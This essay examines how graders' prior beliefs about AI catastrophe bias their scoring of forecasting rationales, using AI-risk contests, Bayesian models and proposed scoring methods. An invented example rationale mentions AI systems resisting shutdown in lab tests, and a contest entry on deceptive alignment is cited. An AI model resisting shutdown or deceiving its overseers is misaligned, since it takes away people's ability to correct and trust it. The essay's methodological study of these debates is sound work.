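The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed so much. They also gave almost the same probability that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. The best crux they found was whether evaluators would discover dangerous abilities, such as autonomous replication, in AI systems by 2030. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups.

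The two groups also had different standards for a good argument. Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future and wanted real-world demonstrations. The two groups would probably grade the same theoretical rationale differently. Whether this would be bias depends on how consistently they apply their standards. In the comments under the announcement, one reader asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on every subject or only on AI, which would be special pleading. Another replied that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on long arguments, while sceptics can point to the historical record. The institute lists the question as open. To be consistent, sceptics should also mark down a long theoretical argument that ends in reassurance.

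Commenters disagreed most sharply about what it means that the sceptics were not persuaded. One commenter, a superforecaster, thought it a bad sign for the case for AI risk, arguing that if smart people with good track records spend dozens of hours on a complicated argument and still reject it, the argument probably isn't strong enough to overcome the poor record of complicated arguments about the future. The commenter added that concerned people have more reason to be biased, because their work is among the most important in history if they are right, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%.

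Others objected that the institute had picked these superforecasters for their low estimates, and that failing to persuade the ones who disagree most is quite different evidence from failing to persuade a random sample. One of the two domain experts in the sceptical group defended the result, arguing that the sceptics could have started low and still raised their estimates by a few points as they found flaws in their earlier thinking. The first commenter accepted the point about selection but replied that the 2022 tournament had drawn its superforecasters more or less at random, and they hadn't changed their estimates much either.

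This reply deals with persuasion fairly well. The other objection is that superforecasters earned their reputations on geopolitical questions that resolve within months. It has also gained some support, since superforecasters did no better overall than the experts on the tournament's early questions. A superforecaster's rejection of an argument therefore deserves no extra weight.

Percentage points also give a misleading picture of who moved. Under Bayes' rule, an argument multiplies a reader's odds, p/(1 − p), by a factor that measures the strength of its evidence. An argument strong enough to multiply the odds by ten would have raised the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to only about 1%, and the groups would still have been about 20 points apart. The sceptics' median odds actually rose by a factor of 1.2, and the concerned group's fell by a factor of 1.33. Both changes are small, and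 the sceptics may have had little to do with the concerned group's change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

None of this shows whether either group judged the other's arguments fairly. A sceptic may have kept the same forecast because the arguments were weak, because dislike of the conclusion made them look weak, or because the sceptic already knew them. Someone who has taken an argument into account shouldn't change their forecast when they hear it again, however good it is, and the superforecasters in the group had already debated AI risk in the 2022 tournament. Grades could have distinguished these cases better than forecasts can, because people can give an argument 8 out of 10 without changing their minds.

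Arguments about AI sometimes change researchers' minds. In *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, interviewers asked researchers about the alignment problem, and five to six months later 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This result measures influence and doesn't show how the researchers judged the quality of the arguments they heard.

### The Future Fund prize and its published 15%

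In September 2022, the Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for essays that would change its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the prize, estimated a 15% chance of extinction or a drastically curtailed future through loss of control of AI if people developed artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any human job) by 2070. This estimate was Beckstead's own and not necessarily shared by the rest of the fund. An essay would win $500,000 for moving the estimate below 7% or above 35%, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%.

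Judges rarely publish their priors like this, and it is useful because entrants and outsiders can see which conclusions the judge already finds believable. The thresholds weren't symmetrical, however. An essay had to divide the odds by about 2.3 to move the judge from 15% to 7%, but multiply them by about 3.1 to reach 35%. For the largest prize, the factors were 5.7 downwards and 17 upwards. A sceptical essay therefore needed weaker evidence than a concerned one to win the same money, provided the judge weighed both fairly.

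Beckstead admitted that entrants might doubt this, because the fund's staff had spent tens of millions of dollars in the area and would have to admit a mistake. As a check, superforecasters chosen by the company Good Judgment would review entries independently. If they thought the fund had wrongly denied an essay one of the large prizes, the fund would pay its author at least $200,000, for up to one essay per question.

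The jury would have been only a partial check, because it would have seen only a subset of essays that readers had nominated or highly upvoted. Entrants had to post most essays on three forums where concern about AI is common, or have the fund link to them there. The fund also planned to rely on researchers it trusted to decide what was worth engaging with. Both the fund and the jury could have missed a sceptical essay that forum readers disliked.

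Nobody found out how often the jury would have disagreed with the fund. FTX filed for bankruptcy before the December deadline, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

### The Open Philanthropy contest and its sceptical winners

Open Philanthropy, a much larger foundation that also funds work on AI risk, launched a successor in March 2023 with $225,000 in prizes and its own employees as judges. According to the contest rules (Open Philanthropy, 2023), the judges' estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. The foundation kept their names secret so that entrants couldn't tailor their entries to one judge's beliefs. Even the lowest estimate was about 40 times the sceptical group's final median in the adversarial collaboration. Only the contest's estimates assume AGI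 by 2070, but that can hardly explain the whole gap, so most likely no judge belonged to the sceptical camp.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners from 135 entries. Most of them argued for less risk or slower progress than the judges expected. One first prize went to an essay arguing that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years, and the other to a rebuttal of an argument that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour. The other winners included *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Open Philanthropy separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its tournament report, as the best recent challenge to the foundation's views on AI.

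A panel with a strong belief bias might be expected to prefer essays that agreed with it. But the rules gave 67% of the score to how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and 33% to how well it clarified the underlying concepts. On a ten-point scale, that is 6.7 points for changing beliefs and 3.3 for clarity. Suppose a judge adds 2 points to any essay whose conclusion they share. A perfectly clear essay that agrees with the judge and changes nothing scores 3.3 + 2 = 5.3. An equally clear sceptical essay that earns half the points for changing beliefs scores 3.3 + 3.35 = 6.65. The sceptical essay wins, although the judge is as biased as before. (An essay that agreed with the judge's overall estimate could still earn some of the 6.7 points, for example by changing the judge's reasons, so the example exaggerates the contrast.)

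It is also unclear what share of the 135 entries was sceptical. If five out of six were, a panel choosing at random would pick five sceptical winners on average. Bias could also have affected which sceptical essays won. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, acknowledged in a comment on its forum announcement that judges might miss an excellent point from someone with a radically different worldview because they would be less familiar with that worldview's style and conventions. A sceptic who shared the judges' vocabulary and starting assumptions had an advantage over one who didn't. Blind grading wouldn't remove that advantage, and the rules promised blind grading only for the first round, which screened out entries not made in good faith.

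The philosopher David Thorstad asked in the same thread for judges from outside the foundation. Schukraft replied that the contest was meant to update the foundation's own thinking, which an outside judge would find harder to represent. That is a reasonable answer for a funder deciding where to spend its money, but it means that the prizes measured influence on particular readers. An organiser who wants to know which reasoning is best therefore can't use the method unchanged. Karger and colleagues' formula also rewards rationales for changing a reader's forecast, but it subtracts from the reward when the forecast moves away from the truth. Without a known outcome, the contests could reward only the size of the change, so a misleading essay could earn as much as a correct one.

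More encouragingly, the judges said they sometimes liked an entry because it argued crisply for a conclusion they rejected, as a fair grader should be able to do. But this is their own account, and Schukraft also wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. The foundation had the judges' estimates, which ranged from 5% to 50%, and had them choose from at least 24 finalists. Comparing the marks that the least and most worried judges gave the same essays would have come close to measuring the agreement effect among real graders of AI-risk arguments, but the announcement of the winners doesn't include individual marks.

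## When a grader's own view may properly affect a grade

A grader who marks down a rationale because its conclusion is hard to believe may be reasoning well. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend who lives in the hills outside Berkeley, California. Most people would believe her if she reported a coyote near her house, but would assume she was mistaken, lying or hallucinating if she reported a polar bear, even though her evidence is of the same kind. A grader who puts AI catastrophe at 0.1% can argue that a rationale for 20% deserves similar suspicion. If that is right, some of the agreement effect, which reached about two points on a six-point scale in experiments, is reasonable, and an organiser who removed all of it would make the grades worse.

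### Koehler's parapsychologists and sceptics

Koehler made this case in a 1993 paper on how prior beliefs influence scientists' judgments of evidence. MacCoun (1998) summarises its two experiments in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*. In one, Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then showed them studies of low or high quality. They rated a study more favourably when it agreed with their new belief, and the effect was larger when the belief was strong. People have little reason to care about a made-up issue, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the result.

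The other experiment used professionals with opposing views on extrasensory perception. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom about 74 and 39 replied. Each judged a report of an invented telepathy experiment. The report described either good or poor methods for choosing targets at random and keeping sender and receiver apart, and either a positive or a negative result. Both groups gave higher ratings when the result matched their beliefs. The sceptics appeared to do this more, but the difference was only marginally significant.

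A sceptic can defend those ratings. Telepathy conflicts with much well-tested knowledge, so when an experiment seems to find it, the most likely explanation is a mistake that the report doesn't mention. The positive result is therefore evidence against the method. On this view, whichever side has better grounds for confidence should also show the larger agreement effect.

MacCoun accepts the defence if readers, whatever their priors, judge soundly how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other (its diagnosticity) and combine that judgment correctly with their priors. But MacCoun thinks that much of the bias in published experiments lies in the judgment of diagnosticity, which the prior should not affect.

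### Why a surprising claim lowers trust in its source

Hahn and Harris (2014) took the defence further by answering the "neutral evidence principle", which they attribute to the psychologist Jonathan Baron. Under this principle, a piece of evidence should carry the same weight whatever the reader already believes. They argued that readers rarely see evidence directly but get it from someone who may be unreliable, and that what this person claims is one of the few clues to their reliability.

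Suppose a source is reliable with probability 0.5. A reliable source reports the truth 90% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time, no better than a coin. The source now reports that some hypothesis H is true. If a grader's prior for H is p, a reliable source would have made this report with probability

a = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

An unreliable source would have made the claim with probability 0.5, and a reliable one with probability a. The two kinds of source were equally likely at the outset, so by Bayes' rule the probability that this one is reliable is a / (a + 0.5).

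| Prior for H | Chance that a reliable source reports H | Trust in the source afterwards | Belief in H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The grader who expected H now thinks the source is probably reliable, and the grader who doubted H thinks it probably isn't. If an organiser asked both to rate the source, their ratings would be far apart, though neither would have made an error. In a contest on AI risk, H can't be "AI will cause a catastrophe", because neither camp expects one. It could be "the risk is above 10%", a claim to which a sceptic might well give a probability of 0.1 or lower.

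People do reason roughly like this. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested a similar calculation, which assumes that a reliable source is always right. In one scenario, a clinical nurse specialist recommends either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough. Participants lowered their opinion of a source after an unexpected claim, and claims from less trusted sources changed their beliefs less.

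Readers may also infer a motive. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) adds political bias to this kind of calculation. In the model, an implausible claim makes its source look more biased as well as less expert, and the predictions fitted what participants thought a character in a story should conclude. A sceptic who reads a rationale for a 20% estimate might therefore decide that its author belongs to a movement with an agenda, and a concerned reader might suspect that a rationale for 0.1% comes from the AI industry. Either guess could be right, but a grader's job is to mark the text rather than judge its author.

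### What the defence does not cover

The calculation justifies less influence from a grader's own view than it first seems to. The two graders trust the source very differently after the report, but the report should multiply their odds on H by the same factor. It had a 0.7 chance of appearing if H is true and 0.3 if H is false, so that factor is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. In this simple model, the lost trust matters only when the source later makes a claim about something else. If that claim is unrelated to H, it would multiply the believer's odds on it by about 3.0 and the doubter's by only 1.5.

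A grader who applies the lowered trust to the original report counts their prior twice. The doubter would then multiply the odds on H by 1.5 instead of the correct 2.3, and end at 0.15 instead of 0.21. The believer would end slightly too high. Before hearing from the source, a grader with a prior of 0.9 should expect their belief afterwards to average 0.9, because reports for and against H balance out. With double counting, the average rises to 0.93. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) analyses this average shift towards whatever the prior already favours.

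Lord, Ross and Lepper made the same complaint about a famous 1979 experiment, which MacCoun describes. They gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Each group preferred the study that agreed with it, whichever method that study used, and both groups reported that their views had become more extreme. The researchers didn't object to participants judging the studies in the light of their beliefs. They objected to participants then using those judgments to strengthen the same beliefs. (Later studies have confirmed the lopsided ratings much more consistently than the growing extremism.)

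The defence also needs a prior with good grounds. Plenty of evidence shows that polar bears don't live near Berkeley, but nothing comparable exists for AI catastrophe by 2100, and a grader's estimate may depend heavily on whom they know. A badly founded prior is hard to correct. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) describes a "tenacious Bayesian" who gives one of five possibilities a 90% chance and the others 2.5% each. If one of the others is true, it starts 36 times less likely than the favourite. To overtake the favourite, it would need six independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely under the truth as under the favourite. A reader who also distrusts whoever supplies unwelcome evidence could remain wrong permanently. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) points out that evidence can't correct such background beliefs, because the reader has already discounted any evidence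 that conflicts with them.

Hahn and Harris admit that this kind of reasoning sometimes goes badly wrong, but argue that average accuracy is what matters. They cite a 2013 simulation by Erik Olsson in which artificial agents learned from the world and from each other, and adjusted how much they trusted one another. Some ended up believing a falsehood and distrusting everyone who disagreed, but most converged on the truth. This is reasonably reassuring when evidence about the question arrives regularly from the world. It is less reassuring for graders of forecasts about 2100, who have to rely much more on each other's testimony.

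A low prior on an argument's conclusion gives a grader reason to doubt the premises but not the link between the premises and the conclusion, because the doubt carries over to the premises only if that link holds. If the premises guarantee the conclusion, they can't all be true unless the conclusion is. A grader who still gives the conclusion a 10% probability after reading the argument must therefore give the premises, taken together, 10% or less.

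Graders may also differ in which mistake they fear more. MacCoun gives a simple rule for when to accept a hypothesis. If FP is the cost of a false alarm and FN the cost of missing something real, accept it when its probability exceeds

FP / (FP + FN)

Someone who thinks that ignoring a real AI danger would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm should act on a 5% probability of danger. People who weigh these errors differently can justify different decisions from the same evidence but, as MacCoun notes, not different readings of how strong that evidence is. The stakes therefore don't give a concerned grader a reason to raise a rationale's mark.

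### Motivated and reasonable graders can look alike

Suppose two sceptics both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.1%, one because she has studied the record of failed predictions about technology, and the other because he would find a high risk unbearable to think about. Both may give 3 out of 10 to a rationale for a 20% risk. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, explain that this is a general problem, since people who hold a belief because they want it to be true respond to new information much like people who hold it on good evidence.

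Common experimental designs don't show whether a grader's own view affected a grade properly. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise studies that describe identical methods and switch the result, because the switch changes other things besides how welcome the result is, such as how plausible the reader finds it. Similarly, a mirrored pair of rationales can show that marks follow conclusions, but not why.

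An experiment by Michael Thaler, which Little and Nunnari describe, comes closer. Participants gave an estimate they thought equally likely to be too high or too low, then received a possibly false message saying which it was. Since they found both answers equally plausible, they could not judge from the message's content whether it was true, but they still tended to trust it more when it gave the answer they wanted. The design needs a question with a known answer, so nobody can use it directly on catastrophe by 2100.

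Little and Nunnari instead tested for motivated reasoning by varying the order of information, since a rational reader should reach the same view whichever of two facts comes first. In their first study, Americans evaluated real ballot proposals and learned which party's supporters backed each one, either before or after reading reasons for or against it. Participants rated reasons that fitted their existing views as more persuasive, the familiar agreement effect. But the order made no difference, so the researchers found no sign of motivated reasoning.

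In the second study, participants had to argue for or against a proposal. When they learned their side only after reading the information, support for the proposal was about 7% higher among those arguing for it than among those arguing against it. When they knew their side beforehand, the gap was nearly 12%. Someone who grades rationales quietly may resemble the participants in the first study. But many people qualified to grade arguments about AI catastrophe have already argued about it in public, and they may read arguments more as the advocates in the second study did.

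People who are still open to evidence can also rate arguments according to their own opinions. In *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation* (Bardolph and Coulson, 2017), 124 students read six arguments on each of three political issues. They gave higher marks to arguments they agreed with, equally so in one-sided and mixed sets. Yet on average, arguments for a policy moved opinions towards it, arguments against moved them away, and mixed sets left them unchanged. Students with strong convictions hardly changed their opinions compared with how they changed on issues they had read nothing about.

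When an organiser asks graders "How good is this rationale?", a sceptic's low mark may express reasonable doubt about the premises. The organiser can avoid part of this problem by asking only whether the premises support the conclusion. A mark that follows the grader's prior belief is then wrong, whatever the motive.

### A scoring sheet with three questions

| Question | What the grader scores | May the prior affect the mark? |
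|---|---|---|
| Are the premises credible? | How likely the stated facts and assumptions are to be true | Yes, for claims the grader can't check |
| Do the premises support the conclusion? | How far the premises, if true, should move a reader who hadn't considered them | No |
| Is the conclusion plausible? | How believable the stated probability is, all things considered | Yes |

When graders rate the credibility of premises, they should look up whatever they can. If they doubt a premise they can't look up, they should name it and give a reason. "The conclusion is absurd" isn't a sufficient reason, because it would let graders lower their ratings of every premise at once based on their prior about the conclusion.

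When scoring support, graders should treat all the premises as true, as Evans and colleagues told their students to do. But rationales about AI leave a lot unsaid. For example, the two camps have different background beliefs about whether laboratory tests are evidence about AI systems in use. The cleanest solution is to write the missing assumption down as another premise and score its credibility separately.

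Plausibility belongs on the sheet because it is a legitimate judgment that graders will make anyway. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* argues that plausibility should play an important part in evaluating research, such as trials of far-fetched medical treatments. That makes sense for deciding what to believe, but in a contest for good reasoning the plausibility mark mostly records whether the grader agrees, so it shouldn't count towards the prize. Adding all three marks would count the grader's prior twice, once under credibility and again under plausibility.

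Separate questions won't remove the bias by themselves. Edwards and Smith asked students only how far a conclusion followed from its premise, and the students still favoured their own side. Telling graders to set their views aside has limits too. Graders may also look harder for mistakes in arguments whose conclusions they dislike. In a 1977 experiment that MacCoun describes, experts in behaviour modification reviewed versions of a manuscript with identical methods and different results. Reviewers who disliked the results were more likely to notice a genuine mistake that the researcher had left in by accident. The sheet still makes bias in the support mark easier to spot, because graders with different priors should give similar marks there.

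### Scoring an invented rationale

Here is an invented rationale, much shorter than a real one:

> By 2040, AI systems will run most of the world's power grids and weapons. In laboratory tests, some systems have resisted being shut down. No method reliably detects such behaviour before it does harm. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is therefore 20%.

Suppose a concerned grader with a prior of 20% and a sceptical grader with a prior of 0.1% both use the scoring sheet properly to score an argument out of 10.

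| | Concerned grader | Sceptical grader |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of premises | 7 | 4 |
| Support for conclusion | 4 | 4 |
| Plausibility of conclusion | 9 | 1 |
| Average of all three | 6.7 | 3.0 |

The two graders can fairly disagree about credibility. The claim about 2040 is a forecast, and a grader who expects slow progress has reason to doubt it. But both graders can look up the laboratory tests, so their ratings of that claim should end up close together.

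Support deserves a middling mark from both graders. Even if every premise is true, the rationale gives no reason to think a system resisting shutdown would kill a tenth of humanity, when it might only cause a blackout. It also doesn't explain why the answer is 20% and not 2%. Suppose both graders decide that the premises, if true, should multiply a reader's odds of catastrophe by five. A reader who starts at 5% would then move to about 21%, but the sceptic, who starts at 0.1%, would move to only 0.5%. The author seems to have started near 5% without saying so, and that starting point is another premise the sceptic may doubt.

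If the average decided the prize, the two graders would differ by 3.7 points on a rationale whose reasoning they judge identically. If the support mark alone decided it, they wouldn't differ. An organiser who also cares whether the premises are true could average support and credibility. The graders' scores would then be 5.5 and 4.0, and the gap would come entirely from how they rate the premises.

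Each grader could still misjudge support. The concerned grader may know a good argument for why AI systems would seize power, fill the gap from memory and give the author an 8. The sceptic may think the whole idea is science fiction and give it a 1. If the author added the missing step, both support marks should rise. The sceptic's credibility mark might then fall, because the rationale would contain one more premise to doubt.

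## Measuring graders' views and testing whether scores follow them

Graders who score only how well the premises support the conclusion should give similar marks whatever they think of the conclusion. To check this, an organiser needs to know what each grader believed before reading, on the same scale as the rationale's conclusion. The organiser also needs some rationales whose quality doesn't depend on which side they take.

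### Asking graders for a probability

A question about a grader's prior should name the event, the deadline and any condition. Using the 2022 tournament's definition, it could read: "What is the probability that AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before the end of 2100?" The question should also state any assumption behind the rationales, such as the Open Philanthropy contest's assumption of AGI by 2070. Otherwise a grader who doubts the assumption will seem to disagree with a rationale that they might accept.

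The answer format greatly affects the probabilities people report. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another. The second version asked for odds and gave examples, such as the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000). The two medians differ 750,000-fold, while the concerned and sceptical camps differ about 160-fold. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the tournament's organisers say that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but treat it as much bigger than it is when asked to think about it.

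All graders should therefore get the same question in the same format with the same examples. If a grader answers 0%, the organiser should ask for an upper limit, such as "less than 1 in 10,000", because the distance measure described below doesn't work for zero. It also helps to ask for a range, because a grader who says 5% but would accept anything from 1% to 20% partly agrees with many more rationales than one who rules out anything above 7%.

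An organiser can measure graders' familiarity with the subject using Field's questions, which ask respondents how well they know eight terms, on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". Four of the terms, such as instrumental convergence, come from AI safety, and four, such as Markov random fields, come from machine learning. Both kinds are useful because the safety researchers in Field's survey knew the safety terms better than other respondents did, but knew some of the machine-learning terms less well.

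Field also asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements, based on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 interviews. One was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which safety researchers rated 1.29 out of 5 on average and academics 2.93. Graders' answers to such statements can show why two graders who assign the same probability to catastrophe react differently to a rationale, but they can't replace the probability.

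Asking graders for their own estimate before they grade may prime them to mark rationales with that estimate in mind. Asking afterwards can make the persuasive force of good rationales look like an agreement effect. Suppose a grader starts at 1%, reads an excellent rationale for 20%, gives it 9 out of 10 and moves to 10%. An organiser who asks only afterwards will record the 10%, and the grader will seem to have given a high mark to a rationale they already nearly agreed with.

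Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, analyse this trade-off by working out what range of effects is consistent with the data when researchers ask before, ask after, or randomise the order for each participant. They also provide free software for this. Randomising the order suits a survey of hundreds of people better than a panel of twenty. Since the order made no apparent difference in Deans-Browne and Singmann's experiment, a small panel can answer beforehand. Edwards and Smith left four to six weeks between asking students for their opinions and showing them arguments, which should weaken any priming. Asking again after grading shows how much the rationales changed each grader's views.

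### Distance in log-odds

Subtracting a grader's prior from the probability a rationale argues for can hide large disagreements when the prior is small. In percentage points, a grader at 0.1% is about as close to a rationale for 5% as a grader at 15% is to a rationale for 20%, but 5% is fifty times 0.1%, while 20% is only a third more than 15%.

Log-odds deal with this better. The log-odds of a probability p are

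L(p) = log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

and the distance between grader and rationale is the difference between their log-odds, ignoring the sign. Each unit is a tenfold difference in odds. A rationale that concludes 20% has log-odds of −0.60. A grader at 1% (−2.00) is about 1.4 units away from it, and a grader at 10% (−0.95) is about 0.35 away. Under Bayes' rule, evidence would have to multiply the first grader's odds by 25 to bring them to 20%, but the second grader's by only 2.25.

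| Grader's prior | Log-odds | Distance from a rationale for 20% | Distance from a rationale for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| 20% | −0.60 | 0.00 | 2.40 |
| 10% | −0.95 | 0.35 | 2.05 |
| 5% | −1.28 | 0.68 | 1.72 |
| 1% | −2.00 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | −3.00 | 2.40 | 0.00 |

A grader who puts the risk at 5% is much closer to the rationale for 20% if distance is measured in log-odds, but much closer to the rationale for 0.1% if it is measured in percentage points. The midpoint between the two conclusions is 1.6% in log-odds and about 10% in percentage points, so the choice of scale decides which rationale many graders are closer to. Bayes' rule is a reason to use log-odds, but graders may not feel disagreement that way. An organiser with enough marks can calculate both distances and see which one predicts the marks better.

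The distance between a grader's view and a rationale's conclusion probably won't fully explain how the grader reacts. *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs* reports a study of 238 people whose sense of how much two beliefs conflict depended on both the gap between the beliefs and how extreme they were. Extremity was also needed to predict whether people would see those who disagree as biased, cold or incompetent. The step from 1% to 20% is the same size in log-odds as the step from 20% to 86%, but a grader at 20% might react differently to a rationale for 86% than a grader at 1% does to a rationale for 20%. It is therefore worth recording how extreme each conclusion is as well as its distance from the grader's view.

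### Writing and testing mirrored pairs

If concerned graders give higher marks to rationales for high risk, they may be favouring their own side, or those rationales may simply be better. A mirrored pair is meant to rule out the second explanation. Here is the invented rationale about power grids again, with a low-risk version to match:

| Step | High-risk version | Low-risk version |
|---|---|---|
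| Forecast | By 2040, AI systems will run most of the world's power grids and weapons. | By 2040, people will still run most of the world's power grids and weapons. |
| Laboratory result | In tests, some systems have resisted being shut down. | In tests, most systems have accepted being shut down. |
| Missing evidence | No method reliably detects such behaviour before it does harm. | Nobody has shown how such behaviour could kill people on a large scale. |
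| Conclusion | The chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 20%. | The chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 0.1%. |

Both versions follow the same steps and, like the original, fail to justify the size of the estimate. The original seemed to assume a starting point of 5%. From there, reaching 20% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 5, while reaching 0.1% takes evidence that divides them by about 53. The low-risk version therefore needs much stronger evidence, but its evidence is similar, so a fair grader could give it a lower mark for support.

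To fix this, both versions can start from the same estimate and present evidence that shifts the odds by the same factor. From 2%, evidence that multiplies the odds by ten leads to 17%, and evidence that divides them by ten leads to 0.2%. The writer can then put "a reasonable starting estimate is 2%" in both texts and change the conclusions to 17% and 0.2%.

Before using a pair, the organiser should test it on people outside the panel. Testers with priors near 2% are the most useful, because the two conclusions are equally far from their view. If they consistently prefer one version, the other needs work. They should also rate each premise's credibility separately, since a pair with matching overall marks may still contain a forecast that hardly anyone believes. A few testers from each camp can look for objections that the writer missed on the side they know best.

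Each grader should see only one version of a pair. A grader who sees both and recognises the test can give them equal marks whatever they think of them. In the 2024 experiment by Deans-Browne and colleagues, each participant saw only one argument on each topic, drawn from six that the researchers had written. A contest organiser can similarly give each grader one version from each of several pairs, covering different lines of argument, and mix these with the real entries.

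Suppose concerned graders give the high-risk version an average of 7 out of 10 and the low-risk version 4, and sceptical graders do the reverse. Each version then scores 3 points higher with graders who share its conclusion. The agreement effect is the average of these two differences, which is 3 points.

Real results are rarely so tidy, but the same calculation still works. All these panels are invented:

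| Panel | Concerned, high-risk | Concerned, low-risk | Sceptical, high-risk | Sceptical, low-risk | Agreement effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect mirror | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Concerned graders more generous | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| High-risk version rated better overall | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Sceptics show no preference | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

A grader's general generosity cancels out because it raises both of their marks. A difference in quality between the versions also cancels out when both camps see it. In the last row, only the concerned graders appear biased. But if the pretest was poor and the high-risk version really is 3 points better, they marked it correctly and the sceptics missed the difference. The agreement effect measures how far apart the camps are, but identifying which camp is at fault requires a well-matched pair.

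The effect may also differ between the two versions. In Jirschitzka, Kimmerle and Cress's *A New Method for Re-Analyzing Evaluation Bias* (2016), users of a German website on digital teaching and a separate group, mostly students, rated six arguments about online courses or mobile learning, ranging from strongly against to strongly in favour. Readers' attitudes affected their ratings of all the arguments in favour, and the effect was larger for more extreme arguments. Ratings of the arguments against showed no such regular pattern. These topics are much less heated than AI catastrophe, but the results are a reason to calculate the two differences separately before averaging them, and to include versions with moderate conclusions such as 5%.

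### A regression for real entries

Mirrored pairs take a lot of work, and real contest entries don't come in pairs. A regression can use every mark on the panel:

score = β₀ + u + v + β₁Q + β₂A + β₃(Q × A) + error

| Term | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| u | How lenient this grader is with every rationale |
| v | Whatever makes this rationale score higher or lower with everyone, apart from its rated quality |
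| Q | The rationale's quality, as rated independently of the panel |
| A | Agreement: the log-odds distance between grader and rationale with a minus sign, so that 0 is complete agreement |
| Q × A | Whether agreement changes how much quality counts |

β₂ is the number of points that a rationale gains for each unit it lies closer to the grader's own view. In the mirrored example, suppose the conclusions are 17% and 0.2% and the graders in each camp hold exactly those views. The camps are then 2 units apart, so a 3-point agreement effect means a β₂ of 1.5. The regression can also say something about graders who belong to neither camp. A grader at 5% is 0.6 units from the high-risk conclusion and 1.4 from the low-risk one, and should mark the high-risk version about 1.2 points higher.

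If β₃ is negative, agreement raises the scores of weak rationales more than those of good ones, as the syllogism experiments suggested. If it is positive, graders respond more to quality when they agree. If it is zero, agreement adds the same number of points to every rationale.

Q, the quality of a rationale, is the hardest part to get right. If it comes from the panel's own average marks, it already contains the bias the regression should detect. The organiser could get quality ratings from a separate group balanced between the camps, or create a known difference in quality by removing a necessary step from some copies of a good rationale. The second method gives a more trustworthy Q, but only for flaws the organiser thought of.

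Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues fitted a similar model to marks from 112 people who each rated eight arguments. They also included the square of each person's belief, because people with strong views in either direction may rate all arguments differently from neutral people. The fullest version of the model didn't produce stable estimates, so they simplified it, and the squared term was statistically significant only in the simplified version. A contest panel usually has fewer marks, so it should start with a simple model.

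Even 896 ratings gave imprecise estimates. The effect of agreement, from one end of the belief scale to the other, was between 0.9 and 1.5 points, and the effect of quality was between 0.40 and 0.96. At the extremes of these ranges, agreement could matter about as much as quality or nearly four times as much.

Leaving out v is a common mistake. If one rationale for high risk happens to be beautifully written, fifty graders will all give it high marks, and an analysis without v will treat those marks as fifty separate pieces of evidence that rationales for high risk are good. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain that ignoring differences between items can make false positives far more common. The same happens if the software treats each grader's rationales as a separate set when all graders marked the same ones.

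### When side and style go together

In a regression on real entries, a grader's agreement with a rationale's conclusion isn't randomly assigned, because writers choose their own conclusions. If writers on the two sides argue differently, graders may be responding to the style rather than the conclusion. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for such differences in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which often features AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break what guests said about AI's risks and impacts into 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and had no objection to 196.

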